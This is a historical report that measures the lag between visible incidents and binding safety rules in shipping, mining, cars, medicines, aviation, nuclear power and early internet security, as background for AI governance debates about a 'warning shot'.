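# How quickly industries adopt binding safety rules after their first visible incident

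## What counts as a first incident, and when is safety institutionalised?

Safety regulation is the set of legal duties that a government places on an industry to keep its products and operations from hurting people. Governments imposed many of these duties after an accident. Passenger ships, coal mines, medicines, airliners and nuclear plants all came under stricter law after disasters that made the news, and computer networks sometimes have too. The time between disaster and law has ranged from weeks to a generation.

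People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken a new interest in this history. According to an essay in the newsletter The Option Space, many of them expect governments to act after a "warning shot", an incident short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger to come. Whether they are right to expect a quick response depends partly on how quickly rules followed incidents in the past. That speed is hard to state because "how long did it take?" has several correct answers, even for a single, very well documented disaster.

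In this report, an incident is a failure that causes harm or plainly could have. An industry's first visible incident is the first that the public and lawmakers notice and attribute to its technology. A binding rule is a statute, regulation, order or treaty whose breach carries a legal consequence, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. The response lag is the time from the day an incident becomes public to a named stage of the response.

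### Five stages of a response

1. A voluntary measure: firms adopt a code, pledge or practice that they can drop without legal penalty.
2. A first binding rule: a legislature, regulator, head of government or group of states adopts something with legal force.
3. The rule in force: the duties apply and officials can enforce them, often long after the signing.
4. Actual enforcement: inspectors, money and penalties exist, and officials use them.
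5. Survival: some years later the rule still applies, or a successor carries its duties on.

Safety is institutionalised when a response reaches the survival stage. By then, protection no longer depends on firms' goodwill or on fresh memories of the accident. Many responses stop earlier, and the time taken to reach one stage is a poor guide to the time taken to reach the next.

### The Titanic, stage by stage

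The British liner Titanic struck an iceberg on the night of 14 April 1912 and sank early on 15 April, killing 1,503 people according to the Liverpool Mercury's *Past losses with loss of life* (1913). The official investigation, the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, reported in *Board of Trade's Administration* that the ship carried 2,201 people and had room in its boats for 1,178.

Voluntary measures came within a week of the sinking, though no law would have stopped the companies from reversing them. GG Archives' *Anatomy of the RMS Titanic Disaster* reports an announcement on 20 April that steamers of the International Mercantile Marine, the group that owned the Titanic's operator, would carry boats and rafts for everyone aboard. Papers Past's *For the Future*, a cable report of 22 April, says the Hamburg-Amerika and Canadian Pacific companies had also decided to provide lifeboats for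 all.

The U.S. Congress (1912) strengthened a 1910 act on ships' radio on 23 July, three weeks before it passed the US Radio Act, the law usually associated with the disaster. Ships now needed two operators, one of them on duty at all times under way, and a backup power supply that could send a call 100 miles for at least four hours. A captain who wilfully ignored these duties at sea faced a $100 penalty. The Radio Act (U.S. Congress, 1912) required stations and operators to have licences, with fines of up to $500 for unlicensed operation, and gave distress calls absolute priority over other traffic.

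Neither act dealt with lifeboats, although American newspapers were complaining about them within days and the United States Senate Inquiry's *Recommendations* included enough boats for everyone aboard. A quick response can therefore leave out what most upset people.

Britain dealt with lifeboats first. The Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated shipping, set the requirements, and by September 1912 it had drafted revised rules with boat places for everyone on board, a London correspondent reported in *Life-Saving at Sea* (Papers Past). Shipowners opposed the rules. In the Commons that October, a member speaking for the industry said the draft failed the one test that mattered, whether it made life at sea safer (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1912). The Board made its final rules on 17 January 1913, and its president told the House that they would take effect on 1 March (Hansard,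 1913).

The best source on actual enforcement is the *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation* by Eugene Chamberlain (1912), the US official in charge of ship radio, which describes hurried preparations for the Radio Act. Congress voted the money on 26 August, candidates for inspector sat an examination on 25 September, and the new inspectors reached their posts by 18 November, but their special testing instruments would not arrive until January. Chamberlain expected gaps in enforcement when the act took effect on 13 December, and no enforcement at all in the interior states before 1913. His inspectors had already found some ships about to sail with dead radio sets, even though the 1910 act required working ones. Three inspectors made 2,207 inspections in the year to June 1912. Enforcement capacity grew after press attention had faded, as a trade journal notice in Maritime History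 of the Great Lakes (1916) gives 12 inspectors and 6,155 inspections for a later year.

The international response took much longer. Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913 and signed the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea on 20 January 1914. Its provisions included lifeboats for everyone, continuous radio watches on the larger classes of ship, regular inspections and an ice patrol, according to the National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. The First World War then began, and a second conference agreed a replacement on 31 May 1929. The replacement came into force on 1 January 1933, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's treaty record, *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea with Annexed Regulations*.

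| Stage | Event | Date | Lag from 15 April 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary measure | Lifeboat pledge by the Titanic's owners | 20 April 1912 | 5 days |
| First binding rule | US act on constant radio watch | 23 July 1912 | 99 days |
| Binding rule | US Radio Act | 13 August 1912 | 120 days |
| Binding rule | British lifeboat rules | 17 January 1913 | 277 days |
| Treaty signed | First safety convention | 20 January 1914 | 21 months |
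| In force | US radio watch, ocean passenger ships | 1 October 1912 | 169 days |
| In force | US Radio Act | 13 December 1912 | 242 days |
| In force | British lifeboat rules | 1 March 1913 | 320 days |
| In force | Second safety convention | 1 January 1933 | 20 years 8 months |
| Enforcement | US radio inspectors at their posts | 18 November 1912 | 217 days |

The interval can correctly be given as four months, if measured to the American radio law, or as two decades, if measured to a working worldwide rule in 1933. British passengers were assured of a lifeboat seat well before then, under the domestic rules of 1913.

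The 1914 convention shows why "in force" needs a strict definition. The war prevented it from coming into force, according to *History of life-saving appliances requirements* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. But two official treaty registers list it as in force on 1 July 1915: UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* and the Dutch Verdragenbank's *International Convention for the safety of life at sea*, which also gives an end date of 1 January 1933.

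Both accounts are partly right. Five countries ratified the convention, so it existed on paper between them. But when the British Foreign Secretary deposited his country's ratification in December 1914, he reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the fighting stopped. Parliament had already passed an act to apply the convention from 1 July 1915, with a clause that let the government postpone it for up to a year at a time. The government was still postponing it ten years after the war, when an order in The London Gazette (1928) moved the start to January 1930. The Spectator (1929) complained that no ratifying state had enforced all the regulations, though Marine Review (1929) noted that individual countries had put parts of them into operation. Since being in force means that the duties apply and officials can enforce them, the convention as a whole never came into force.

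According to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, new versions of the convention followed in 1948, 1960 and 1974, and the 1974 version, much amended, is still in force. Later laws moved American radio licensing to a new body, the Federal Communications Commission, but the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *August 1912* treats the Radio Act as the precedent for all later American radio regulation.

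### Statutes, agency rules, orders and standards

Those lags vary partly because of the kind of legal instrument involved. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, like the two American acts of 1912. An agency rule is a regulation that a ministry or regulator writes under standing authority, meaning powers the legislature has already given it, so no new statute is needed. The Board of Trade had this authority under section 427 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1894. According to the text in the Irish Statute Book, lifeboat rules had to lie before both Houses of Parliament for forty days, and then had effect "as if enacted in this Act".

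An executive order is a direction from a head of government to officials, and it also rests on powers the issuer already holds. A president can sign one in a day, and the next president can usually revoke it just as quickly. President Truman used one to put the 1948 version of the safety convention into effect in the United States, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. A treaty binds states to each other and generally needs ratification and then domestic law before it binds a shipowner.

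A standard is a technical specification, such as how strong a lifejacket must be or how to test a raft. It becomes binding only when a rule adopts it. For example, the IMO's code on life-saving appliances is mandatory because the 1974 convention makes it so, while its document on how to test the same appliances is titled a recommendation.

In 1912, using standing authority was slower than passing a law, even though it skips the legislature. After the Titanic sank, Congress took 99 days to pass its first act and the Board of Trade took 277 to make its rules, partly because Congress already had bills under way and the Board faced angry shipowners. Regulators can also leave standing authority unused. The top category in the Board's table of minimum lifeboats was ships of "10,000 and upwards" tons, and it stayed that way from 1894 to 1912 while the largest liners grew to more than 46,000 tons.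 Under that table, the Titanic legally needed boat and raft space for only 962 people.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, who had advised leaving the table alone, gave the inquiry several reasons, including that owners were already carrying more boats than the law required, so the state should hold back. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, drew the opposite conclusion, that some of these owners evidently thought the minimum too low. I think Mersey's side of such a dispute is stronger only when some firms lag behind the careful ones, as a Board committee had found among emigrant ships in 1886. Voluntary measures may come first in the list of stages, but they can also give a regulator a reason to go no further.

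### Which failure was the first?

Many passenger ships had sunk with heavy loss of life before the Titanic. The Liverpool Mercury's list also includes the Sirio, an Italian emigrant ship wrecked off Spain in 1906 (300 dead), the Waratah, which vanished off Durban in 1909 (211), and the General Chanzy, lost off Minorca in 1910 (200). Whether any of these counts as the first incident depends on how broadly one defines the industry. Chalmers saw no case for new regulation "as long as the record was a clean one". That was a defensible reading of the casualty figures for big Atlantic liners, which he seems to have had in mind, but not for passenger shipping in general.

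The first failure, the first publicised failure and the failure that lawmakers cite can be different events. For the rule that someone must always be listening to a ship's radio, the first failure would be the first time a ship missed a distress call because its only operator was asleep, which probably can't be identified now. The first publicised failure was the stranding of the steamship Prinz Joachim in November 1911, which, by Chamberlain's account, created support for a second operator and a constant watch. On 14 December, a senator introduced a bill to require two operators. The Senate inquiry cited the Titanic, which sank four months later. The first binding rule came about eight months after the Prinz Joachim stranding and 99 days after the Titanic sank.

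Other parts of the response were under way before the sinking too. The Senate had ratified an international radio convention on 3 April 1912, and its committees had spent months drafting the Radio Act to implement it. In London, the Board of Trade had asked its senior officers for bigger lifeboat scales in February 1911. It sent its advisory committee a letter about the revision on 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking, but the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry was satisfied that officials had ordered the letter days earlier. A Commons committee had recommended as early as 1887 that the law require passenger ships to carry boats and other gear for everyone aboard, at least in moderate weather.

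The sinking of the Titanic was a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The Option Space takes the idea of a policy window from the political scientist John Kingdon. A policy window is the short period in which attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide. For the Titanic, this was the spring and summer of 1912, when Congress had a bill before it.

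The rest of this report measures the lag from the day the incident becomes public, because lawmakers cannot respond to a failure they have not heard about and anyone can check the date of publication. For a shipwreck, that is nearly the same as the day of the failure, but other failures can take longer to become public. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow admitted to an accident only after an alarm at a Swedish plant two days later and pressure from Sweden. In computing, the gap can be much longer. The convention makes some governments look quicker than they were, because it leaves out the years in which officials already had warnings and drafts. Where a bill or draft rule predates the incident, as it did in 1912, its date should appear next to the lag.

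## How long did older industries take?

Congress passed an effective boiler law 36 years after American steamboats began blowing up. Coal mines got a federal law with fines for every violation 62 years after their worst disaster, and cars took even longer. But a poisonous medicine led to a new drug law within eight months, and the Chernobyl accident led to two treaties within five months. The fast cases built on something that already existed, such as a bill, an agency or a treaty body, so each account below notes what was in place on the day of the incident.

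### Steamboat boilers

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened aboard the Washington near Marietta, Ohio, on 9 June 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. No agency dealt with steam power, no one had drafted a law, and even engineers did not know why boilers burst. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended boiler tests and two safety valves per boat, one of them locked to prevent tampering, but the state legislature ignored the panel. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but their laws covered only travel within a single state and had very little effect.

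A Supreme Court ruling in 1824 gave Congress the authority over navigable rivers that it needed to regulate steamboats. A boiler explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people that year, but the bill that followed failed (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994). In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis and killed about 60. Another bill failed, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to study the problem. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They showed that boilers could burst from a slow rise in pressure as well as a sudden one, and they disproved a popular theory that the water inside turned into explosive gas. The House received their reports in 1836 and 1837, with a proposal for inspections, minimum standards and penalties.

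Congress already had ample material for a law when all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838. The Senate had passed a bill that January, but the House had refused to take it up. Estimates of the dead range from 81, in White's *Blood and Steam* (2019), to 151, in Langlois and colleagues. After the explosion the House relented, and the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July, 73 days after the disaster.

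The act's duties took effect on 1 October 1838. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months and faced a $500 penalty for running a boat without a licence under the act. Local judges chose the inspectors, who had to state an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The act set no test for reaching that opinion, and the boat's owner paid the inspector a $5 fee. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. If a victim sued, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence, which the owner had to rebut.

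Some of this was severe on paper, but Langlois and colleagues report that many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and that even an honest inspector could not tell by looking that a boiler was weak. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

Congress tried again 14 years later, after a bad run of accidents. A letter writer in Scientific American remembered three explosions within one week that killed more than 200 people. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* lists seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the new act. That death toll seems too high for boilers alone. The rates in Langlois and colleagues imply 16 explosions and 238 deaths in all of 1852 on the western rivers, where most explosions happened. Fires and collisions may explain some of the difference.

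On 30 August 1852, the U.S. Congress passed an act that made inspectors measure the strength of passenger steamers' boilers instead of relying on their own opinion. Once a year, they had to pump water into each boiler, and a high-pressure boiler had to withstand one and a half times its working limit. Inspectors now received salaries, up to $2,000 a year in New York and New Orleans, and lost their posts if they also took fees. Engineers and pilots needed licences. Inspectors could also put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, much as the Philadelphia panel had proposed 35 years earlier. The boiler rules took effect on 1 January 1853 in New Orleans, St. Louis and seven other districts, and on 1 March everywhere else.

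Explosions per person-mile on the western rivers fell by 93% between 1825 and 1851, before the effective law existed, based on figures in Langlois and colleagues. There were 4 explosions in 1825 and 10 in 1851, while travel grew about 36-fold. The Scientific American correspondent believed that disasters had constantly increased until this law, which is roughly true of the number of explosions but not of the risk to a traveller.

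Boat owners and mechanics achieved much of this themselves. Perhaps the most important voluntary measure was the "doctor" pump, which fed water to the boilers while the boat stood still. Older pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. The water level then dropped and the fires weakened the exposed metal, so most explosions happened at or near a dock.

Langlois and colleagues detected no effect from the 1838 act, but the 1852 act did seem to make a difference. The explosion rate was 77% below their projection of the earlier trend in 1853 and 42% below it in 1860. The doctor pump spread in the years just before the act and may explain part of the drop, although they found no similar break when they tried 1848 or 1850 as the turning point. Most likely, the law sped up an improvement that was already well under way.

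### Coal mines

The first bill for a federal mining bureau dates from 1865, according to a history by NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety. Nothing came of it for four decades. In December 1907, a series of coal mine explosions killed more than 600 miners. The explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, on 6 December killed 362 of them and is still the deadliest mining disaster in US history. 168 days after Monongah, Congress voted money to investigate mine explosions. It created the Bureau of Mines on 16 May 1910, by which time a fire at Cherry, Illinois, had killed another 259 people.

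Neither measure required mine owners to do anything. The Bureau of Mines' staff could study explosions, test explosives and train rescuers, but they could not enter a mine without permission. In 1932 they wrote 204 confidential inspection reports, gave 84 of them to the operators and published none. The Bureau later acknowledged that the mining world had wanted a department and had to accept a bureau. Graebner's *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Period* concludes that the Bureau and the parallel campaign for uniform state laws both had minimal effect.

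Some firms improved safety on their own. After an explosion killed 239 miners at the Darr Mine in Pennsylvania on 19 December 1907, its owner gave up open lamps, even though the inquiry had not held the company responsible. But about 1,200 other mines gave up open flames only in 1952 and 1953, when a federal law pushed them to. The use of rock dust grew almost as slowly. By 1922 the Bureau's tests had shown that powdered rock, spread over the surfaces of a mine, helps stop coal dust from exploding. In 1940 only 9.1% of underground bituminous mines used it, but these mines belonged mainly to large firms and produced 55.7% of the coal.

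Federal inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines in 1941, 33 years after the Monongah mine disaster, according to the *History of Mine Safety and Health Legislation* published by the current regulator, MSHA. The inspectors could only recommend changes, and operators adopted about 35% of their recommendations in the first four and a half years. In 1947 Congress authorised the first federal safety standards for coal mines, but the law provided no means of enforcing them and expired after a year, according to MSHA.

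The next law followed an explosion that killed 119 miners at West Frankfort, Illinois, on 21 December 1951. President Truman signed the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act 208 days later. Inspectors could now cite violations and order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. The act also made rock dusting compulsory, and more than 1,500 mines began it within a year. But the act exempted mines with fewer than 15 workers, and owners who broke a safety standard paid a fine only if they also defied a withdrawal order or turned inspectors away.

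When Truman signed the 1952 coal mine safety act, he complained that its safety provisions dealt only with major disasters, which had caused about 7% of coal mine deaths over the previous 20 years (Truman Library, 1952). Roof falls and other small accidents caused most of the rest. e-WV, an encyclopedia of West Virginia, attributes the weakness of this and earlier laws to effective lobbying by coal operators. In 1969, a U.S. House of Representatives committee conceded in *House Report No. 91-563* that the 1952 act had "left much to be desired".

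By then Congress was writing a much stronger law. An explosion near Farmington, West Virginia, had killed 78 miners on 20 November 1968. That was less than a quarter of the toll at Monongah, but medical studies at the time were showing how many miners had black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. President Nixon signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act on 30 December 1969, and it took effect on 30 March 1970, according to ISHN's *Historic coal mine safety law turns 45* (2015). The act required a fine for every violation and four inspections a year at every underground mine, and it set the first limits on dust.

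Enforcement grew quickly. The Bureau had 327 inspectors in March 1970, including trainees, and 1,000 by the middle of 1971. Coal Age reported that fines collected rose from $100,000 in 1970 to more than $8.5 million in 1976. Deaths took longer to fall. In 1970, 255 people died in coal mines, 52 more than in the year before, and in 1973, 132 died. A 1977 act amended the law, extended most of it to other kinds of mine and remains the basis of federal mine safety regulation.

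The 1952 act was arguably the first rule that worked, since it changed practice in thousands of mines. But those changes mainly concerned explosions, and the act left most causes of death to the states. Coal mining did not meet the stricter standard of enforceable duties covering the main dangers until 1970.

### Cars

Historians usually treat the death of Henry Bliss, hit by a taxi in New York in September 1899, as the first fatal car accident in the United States. By 1966 about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Like the other 93% of mining deaths, these deaths happened one or two at a time, and no single crash stood out enough to force a law.

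People were also slow to blame the cars themselves. For decades, safety campaigns concentrated on careless drivers and bad roads. Critics had similarly blamed steamboat explosions on drunken or ignorant engineers. As long as the operator seems to be the problem, better training looks like the answer and people overlook the machine's design.

Car manufacturers and states acted before the federal government. Ford offered seat belts and padded dashboards on its 1956 models, and Wisconsin soon required belts in new cars. A 1964 federal law called for safety standards for cars the government bought, which gave officials technical requirements to build on. Senate hearings on car safety began in 1965. That November the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the industry's designs, and in March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate committee because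 the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader.

The scandal led to binding rules, as disasters had in other industries. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, less than six months after the apology and 67 years after Bliss died. Officials issued the first general standards in January 1967, and most applied to new cars from 1 January 1968.

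As with steamboats, road travel had become much safer before the federal law. Langlois and colleagues report that deaths per million vehicle-miles fell by two-thirds, from 0.182 in 1923 to 1927 to 0.0598 in 1957. But the improvement had nearly stalled by the time Congress acted. The rate fell by only 8% between 1957 and 1967, then by 39% over the next decade. The new standards and the lower speed limits that followed the 1973 oil crisis probably both contributed to that larger drop.

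### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already existed when a medicine caused the drug industry's landmark disaster. It enforced a 1906 act that banned false labels and adulteration but let companies sell new drugs without testing them for safety. A bill to replace that act was introduced in the Senate in June 1933 but was held up in Congress for years, partly by a dispute over which agency should regulate advertising.

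In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had tested the product's flavour but not its toxicity. Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths in October, and the toll eventually passed 100, many of them children. The American Medical Association ran a voluntary review of drugs, but the elixir had not gone through it. FDA inspectors recovered most of the stock on the ground that its label was false, because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal ground to seize it.

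President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became public and five years after the first bill. The disaster sped up the bill and led Congress to add a requirement that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. This requirement took effect on the day of signing, while most of the act's other provisions took effect a year or more later.

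That duty protected Americans from most of the next disaster. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The sedative had been on the West German market since 1957. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the drug never went on general sale there. On 26 November 1961 a German newspaper reported a suspected link with severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. By the usual estimate, the drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

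Once again, Congress already had a bill before it. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, chiefly about prices, and had introduced the bill in April 1961. It gained support in July 1962, when the Washington Post reported Kelsey's refusal. President Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October 1962, 87 days after the article and 318 days after the German report. They required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it, but left out most of Kefauver's measures on prices.

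The new test of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked well enough as a sedative but was unsafe. Congress used Kefauver's bill because it was already available. Countries that had suffered far more took longer to pass a similar law. Britain started a voluntary review scheme in 1964 and passed its Medicines Act in 1968. In 1976 West Germany passed a law requiring proof of safety and effectiveness, which took effect in 1978. The lag after the same disaster therefore ranged from under a year to more than 16 years, depending on the country.

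### The Grand Canyon collision

Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard. They were flying in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid each other and controllers had no duty to keep them apart. The United States already had a regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, but the armed forces directed much of their own traffic through the same skies. President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser that February to plan a better system.

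The government responded piecemeal. In August 1957 Congress set up a temporary board to develop navigation and traffic control equipment. That December, the Civil Aeronautics Administration used its existing powers to designate the airspace above 24,000 feet as controlled. The collision had happened below that, at about 21,000 feet. Civil and military traffic still had no common authority.

Then military jets hit two more airliners, killing 49 people near Las Vegas in April 1958 and 12 over Maryland in May. The day after the Maryland collision, a senator introduced a bill to create a single agency. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958, and the new Federal Aviation Agency took over on 31 December.

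The act came almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, which was quick by the standards of coal mining. The bill took only the last three of those months. People often remember the act as the response to the Grand Canyon, but the lag might have been a good deal longer without the two later collisions.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed every commercial reactor in the United States when a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Little radiation escaped and nobody died immediately, but around 140,000 people left the area, according to The Option Space. The NRC could already change the terms of a licence, and within about six weeks it began ordering owners of other reactors from the same manufacturer to keep them shut until they made specified changes.

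The nuclear industry set up its own voluntary body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. The institute inspects plants, sets standards and compares performance, and it relies heavily on pressure from other operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had acted months earlier, but its general rules took longer. Its regulation on emergency plans, which covered the public within about ten miles of each plant, came into force on 3 November 1980, 586 days after the Three Mile Island accident and almost a year after the institute was set up.

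No treaty followed Three Mile Island, because the harm stayed inside one country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, reassessed its voluntary safety standards and from 1982 sent review teams to plants on request. In 1984 and 1985 it published guidelines on helping other countries after a nuclear accident and on reporting radioactive releases that might cross a border. These measures were not binding, but they gave diplomats a starting point.

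States adopted two conventions on 26 September 1986, 151 days after Moscow admitted to the accident at Chernobyl. The first requires governments to notify other countries of an accident that could spread radiation across a border, and it came into force on 27 October. The second, on assistance, came into force in February 1987. The Option Space argues that such speed would have been very unlikely without the IAEA, which already had nuclear experts and treaty drafters on its staff and the Soviet Union as a member. Nobody can test that claim directly, but the drafting history supports it.

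The speed limited the scope of both conventions. They cover what governments do after an accident, not how reactors are built or run. The first treaty on the safety of the plants themselves, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, came into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl.

### The lags side by side

The lag depends heavily on which accident it is measured from. Steamboats and coal mines look slow when measured from their first or worst disasters, but fast when measured from the last disaster before each law: 73 days after the Moselle, 208 after West Frankfort and 405 after Farmington. Congress could act quickly in all three cases, but its first quick laws were too weak to end the problem. The Grand Canyon lag would also be shorter if measured from the collisions of 1958.

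The table gives both kinds of starting point where they differ. Lags run from the accident, except for the medicines and Chernobyl, where they run from the first public reports. For cars, the lag runs from the first recorded death, although the public came to blame the car itself much later.

| Start event | Already in place | Stage reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Washington, June 1816 | Nothing | Weak act signed, July 1838 | 22 years |
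| Steamboat Washington, June 1816 | Nothing | Effective act signed, August 1852 | 36 years |
| Steamboat Moselle, April 1838 | Bill passed by the Senate; research reports | Weak act signed, July 1838 | 73 days |
| Monongah mine, December 1907 | Earlier bills for a mining bureau | Research bureau created, May 1910 | 2 years 5 months |
| Monongah mine, December 1907 | Earlier bills for a mining bureau | Inspectors' right of entry, 1941 | 33 years |
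| Monongah mine, December 1907 | Earlier bills for a mining bureau | Strong act signed, December 1969 | 62 years |
| West Frankfort mine, December 1951 | Bureau with right of entry | Limited act signed, July 1952 | 208 days |
| Farmington mine, November 1968 | Bureau; 1952 act | Strong act in force, March 1970 | 495 days |
| First US car death, September 1899 | Nothing | Federal act signed, September 1966 | 67 years |
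| First US car death, September 1899 | Nothing | General standards in force, January 1968 | 68 years |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | FDA; bill from 1933 | Safety duty signed and in force, June 1938 | About 8 months |
| Thalidomide, November 1961 | FDA; 1938 act; bill from April 1961 | US amendments signed, October 1962 | 318 days |
| Grand Canyon, June 1956 | Aviation regulator; White House study | New agency in charge, December 1958 | 30 months |
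| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | NRC with standing authority | Industry body, December 1979 | About 8 months |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | NRC with standing authority | Emergency planning rule in force, November 1980 | 586 days |
| Chernobyl, made public 28 April 1986 | IAEA; voluntary guidelines | Notification treaty in force, October 1986 | 182 days |
| Chernobyl, made public 28 April 1986 | IAEA; voluntary guidelines | Reactor safety treaty in force, October 1996 | 10 years 6 months |

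## What did the first worms and data breaches lead to?

Computer networks had their first visible incident on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without help from users. Earlier viruses had spread mainly on shared diskettes, and in 1987 an electronic chain letter had clogged IBM mainframes in many countries, but Morris's worm was the first program to spread across the internet by itself.

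Nobody died and the worm destroyed no files. It led to an emergency response team within two weeks and a criminal conviction within two years, but not to any security duty for the companies whose software it had exploited.

### The Morris worm

Morris wanted to show how weak network security was, according to the Second Circuit's appeal judgment, *United States v. Morris* (1991). He designed the worm to go unnoticed, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. But an administrator could have blocked it by making a computer falsely report that it had a copy, so Morris made the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer, and copies piled up until machines crashed or stopped responding.

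The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that this number had a weak basis. Someone at MIT had estimated that the worm infected 10% of the machines there, and others applied that share to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million.

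Other figures are much higher. Zalud (1989), in *Viruses*, put the cost at $96 million, and Time magazine later wrote that 600,000 computers had been disabled, roughly ten times as many as the internet then had.

University programmers did most of the repair work and cleared most sites by Friday evening, two days after the release. They had no agreed way to reach each other, and many sites had cut themselves off from the network that carried the fixes. Two scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a permanent team to coordinate such work. The Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) opened at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. It had a core staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call.

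CERT could make recommendations but had no authority over anyone, yet it lasted. A worldwide association of similar teams formed in 1990 and eventually had 313 members in 68 countries. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security modeled its own team on CERT. A body without legal power can evidently last after people forget the incident, at least if its members find it useful and the government pays for much of it.

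Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. GAO had doubted that the act would apply, because nobody had used it in a virus case and it was unclear whether slowing a computer down counted as preventing its use. A jury convicted him, and he received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. In March 1991 the Second Circuit upheld the conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to break in but not that he meant to do damage.

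Software makers were partly responsible for the worm's spread. The worm guessed passwords and exploited the trust between computers on local networks, but it also used flaws in two common programs. One of them, a mail program, had a testing feature that should have been turned off in normal releases. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes. Vendors often held a fix for the next version of their software, which could take six to nine months. One large vendor told GAO that a single flaw could require about 12 separate patches and that distributing them could cost millions of dollars.

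GAO recommended that the president's science adviser set up a group of federal agencies to coordinate internet security, including policy on repairs. Two bills then before Congress would have punished people who released harmful programs and let victims sue them, but neither required vendors to fix their products.

This was partly because it was easy to blame a person instead of the product, as with steamboats and cars, and Morris really had broken in. The internet was also still a research network, with about half a million users and no one in charge. Each university or laboratory looked after its own security, so no regulator had existing authority that it could extend to the internet.

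### Microsoft and the worms of 2001 to 2004

By 2001 businesses and households depended on the internet, and most of their computers ran Microsoft software. The Code Red worm that July and the Nimda worm that September attacked Microsoft's web server program. The government had no general power to order Microsoft to write safer code, but customers could switch to other products. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that the worms led some customers to reconsider using the web server.

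On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent a memo to every employee. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprints it in full. When staff had to choose between new features and fixing security problems, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". He mentioned the previous year's viruses and the attacks of 11 September, but he mainly argued that people would not use .NET, the platform for online services that Microsoft was about to launch, unless they trusted the company's software.

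The Register suspected a publicity exercise because Microsoft had taken years to make a simple change that stopped harmful email attachments from opening automatically. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) was more receptive but argued that Microsoft would have to earn trust.

Microsoft did stop work on new code. On 1 February its head of privacy announced that programmers would spend a month looking for flaws in the old code instead, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014). Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"* puts the cost of retraining more than 13,000 Windows staff at over $200 million.

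More worms followed in 2003. Slammer spread in January through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier, and Blaster spread in August through a Windows flaw patched less than a month earlier. Many users had not installed the patches, a problem GAO had described in 1989. Microsoft began releasing patches on a fixed monthly schedule later in 2003.

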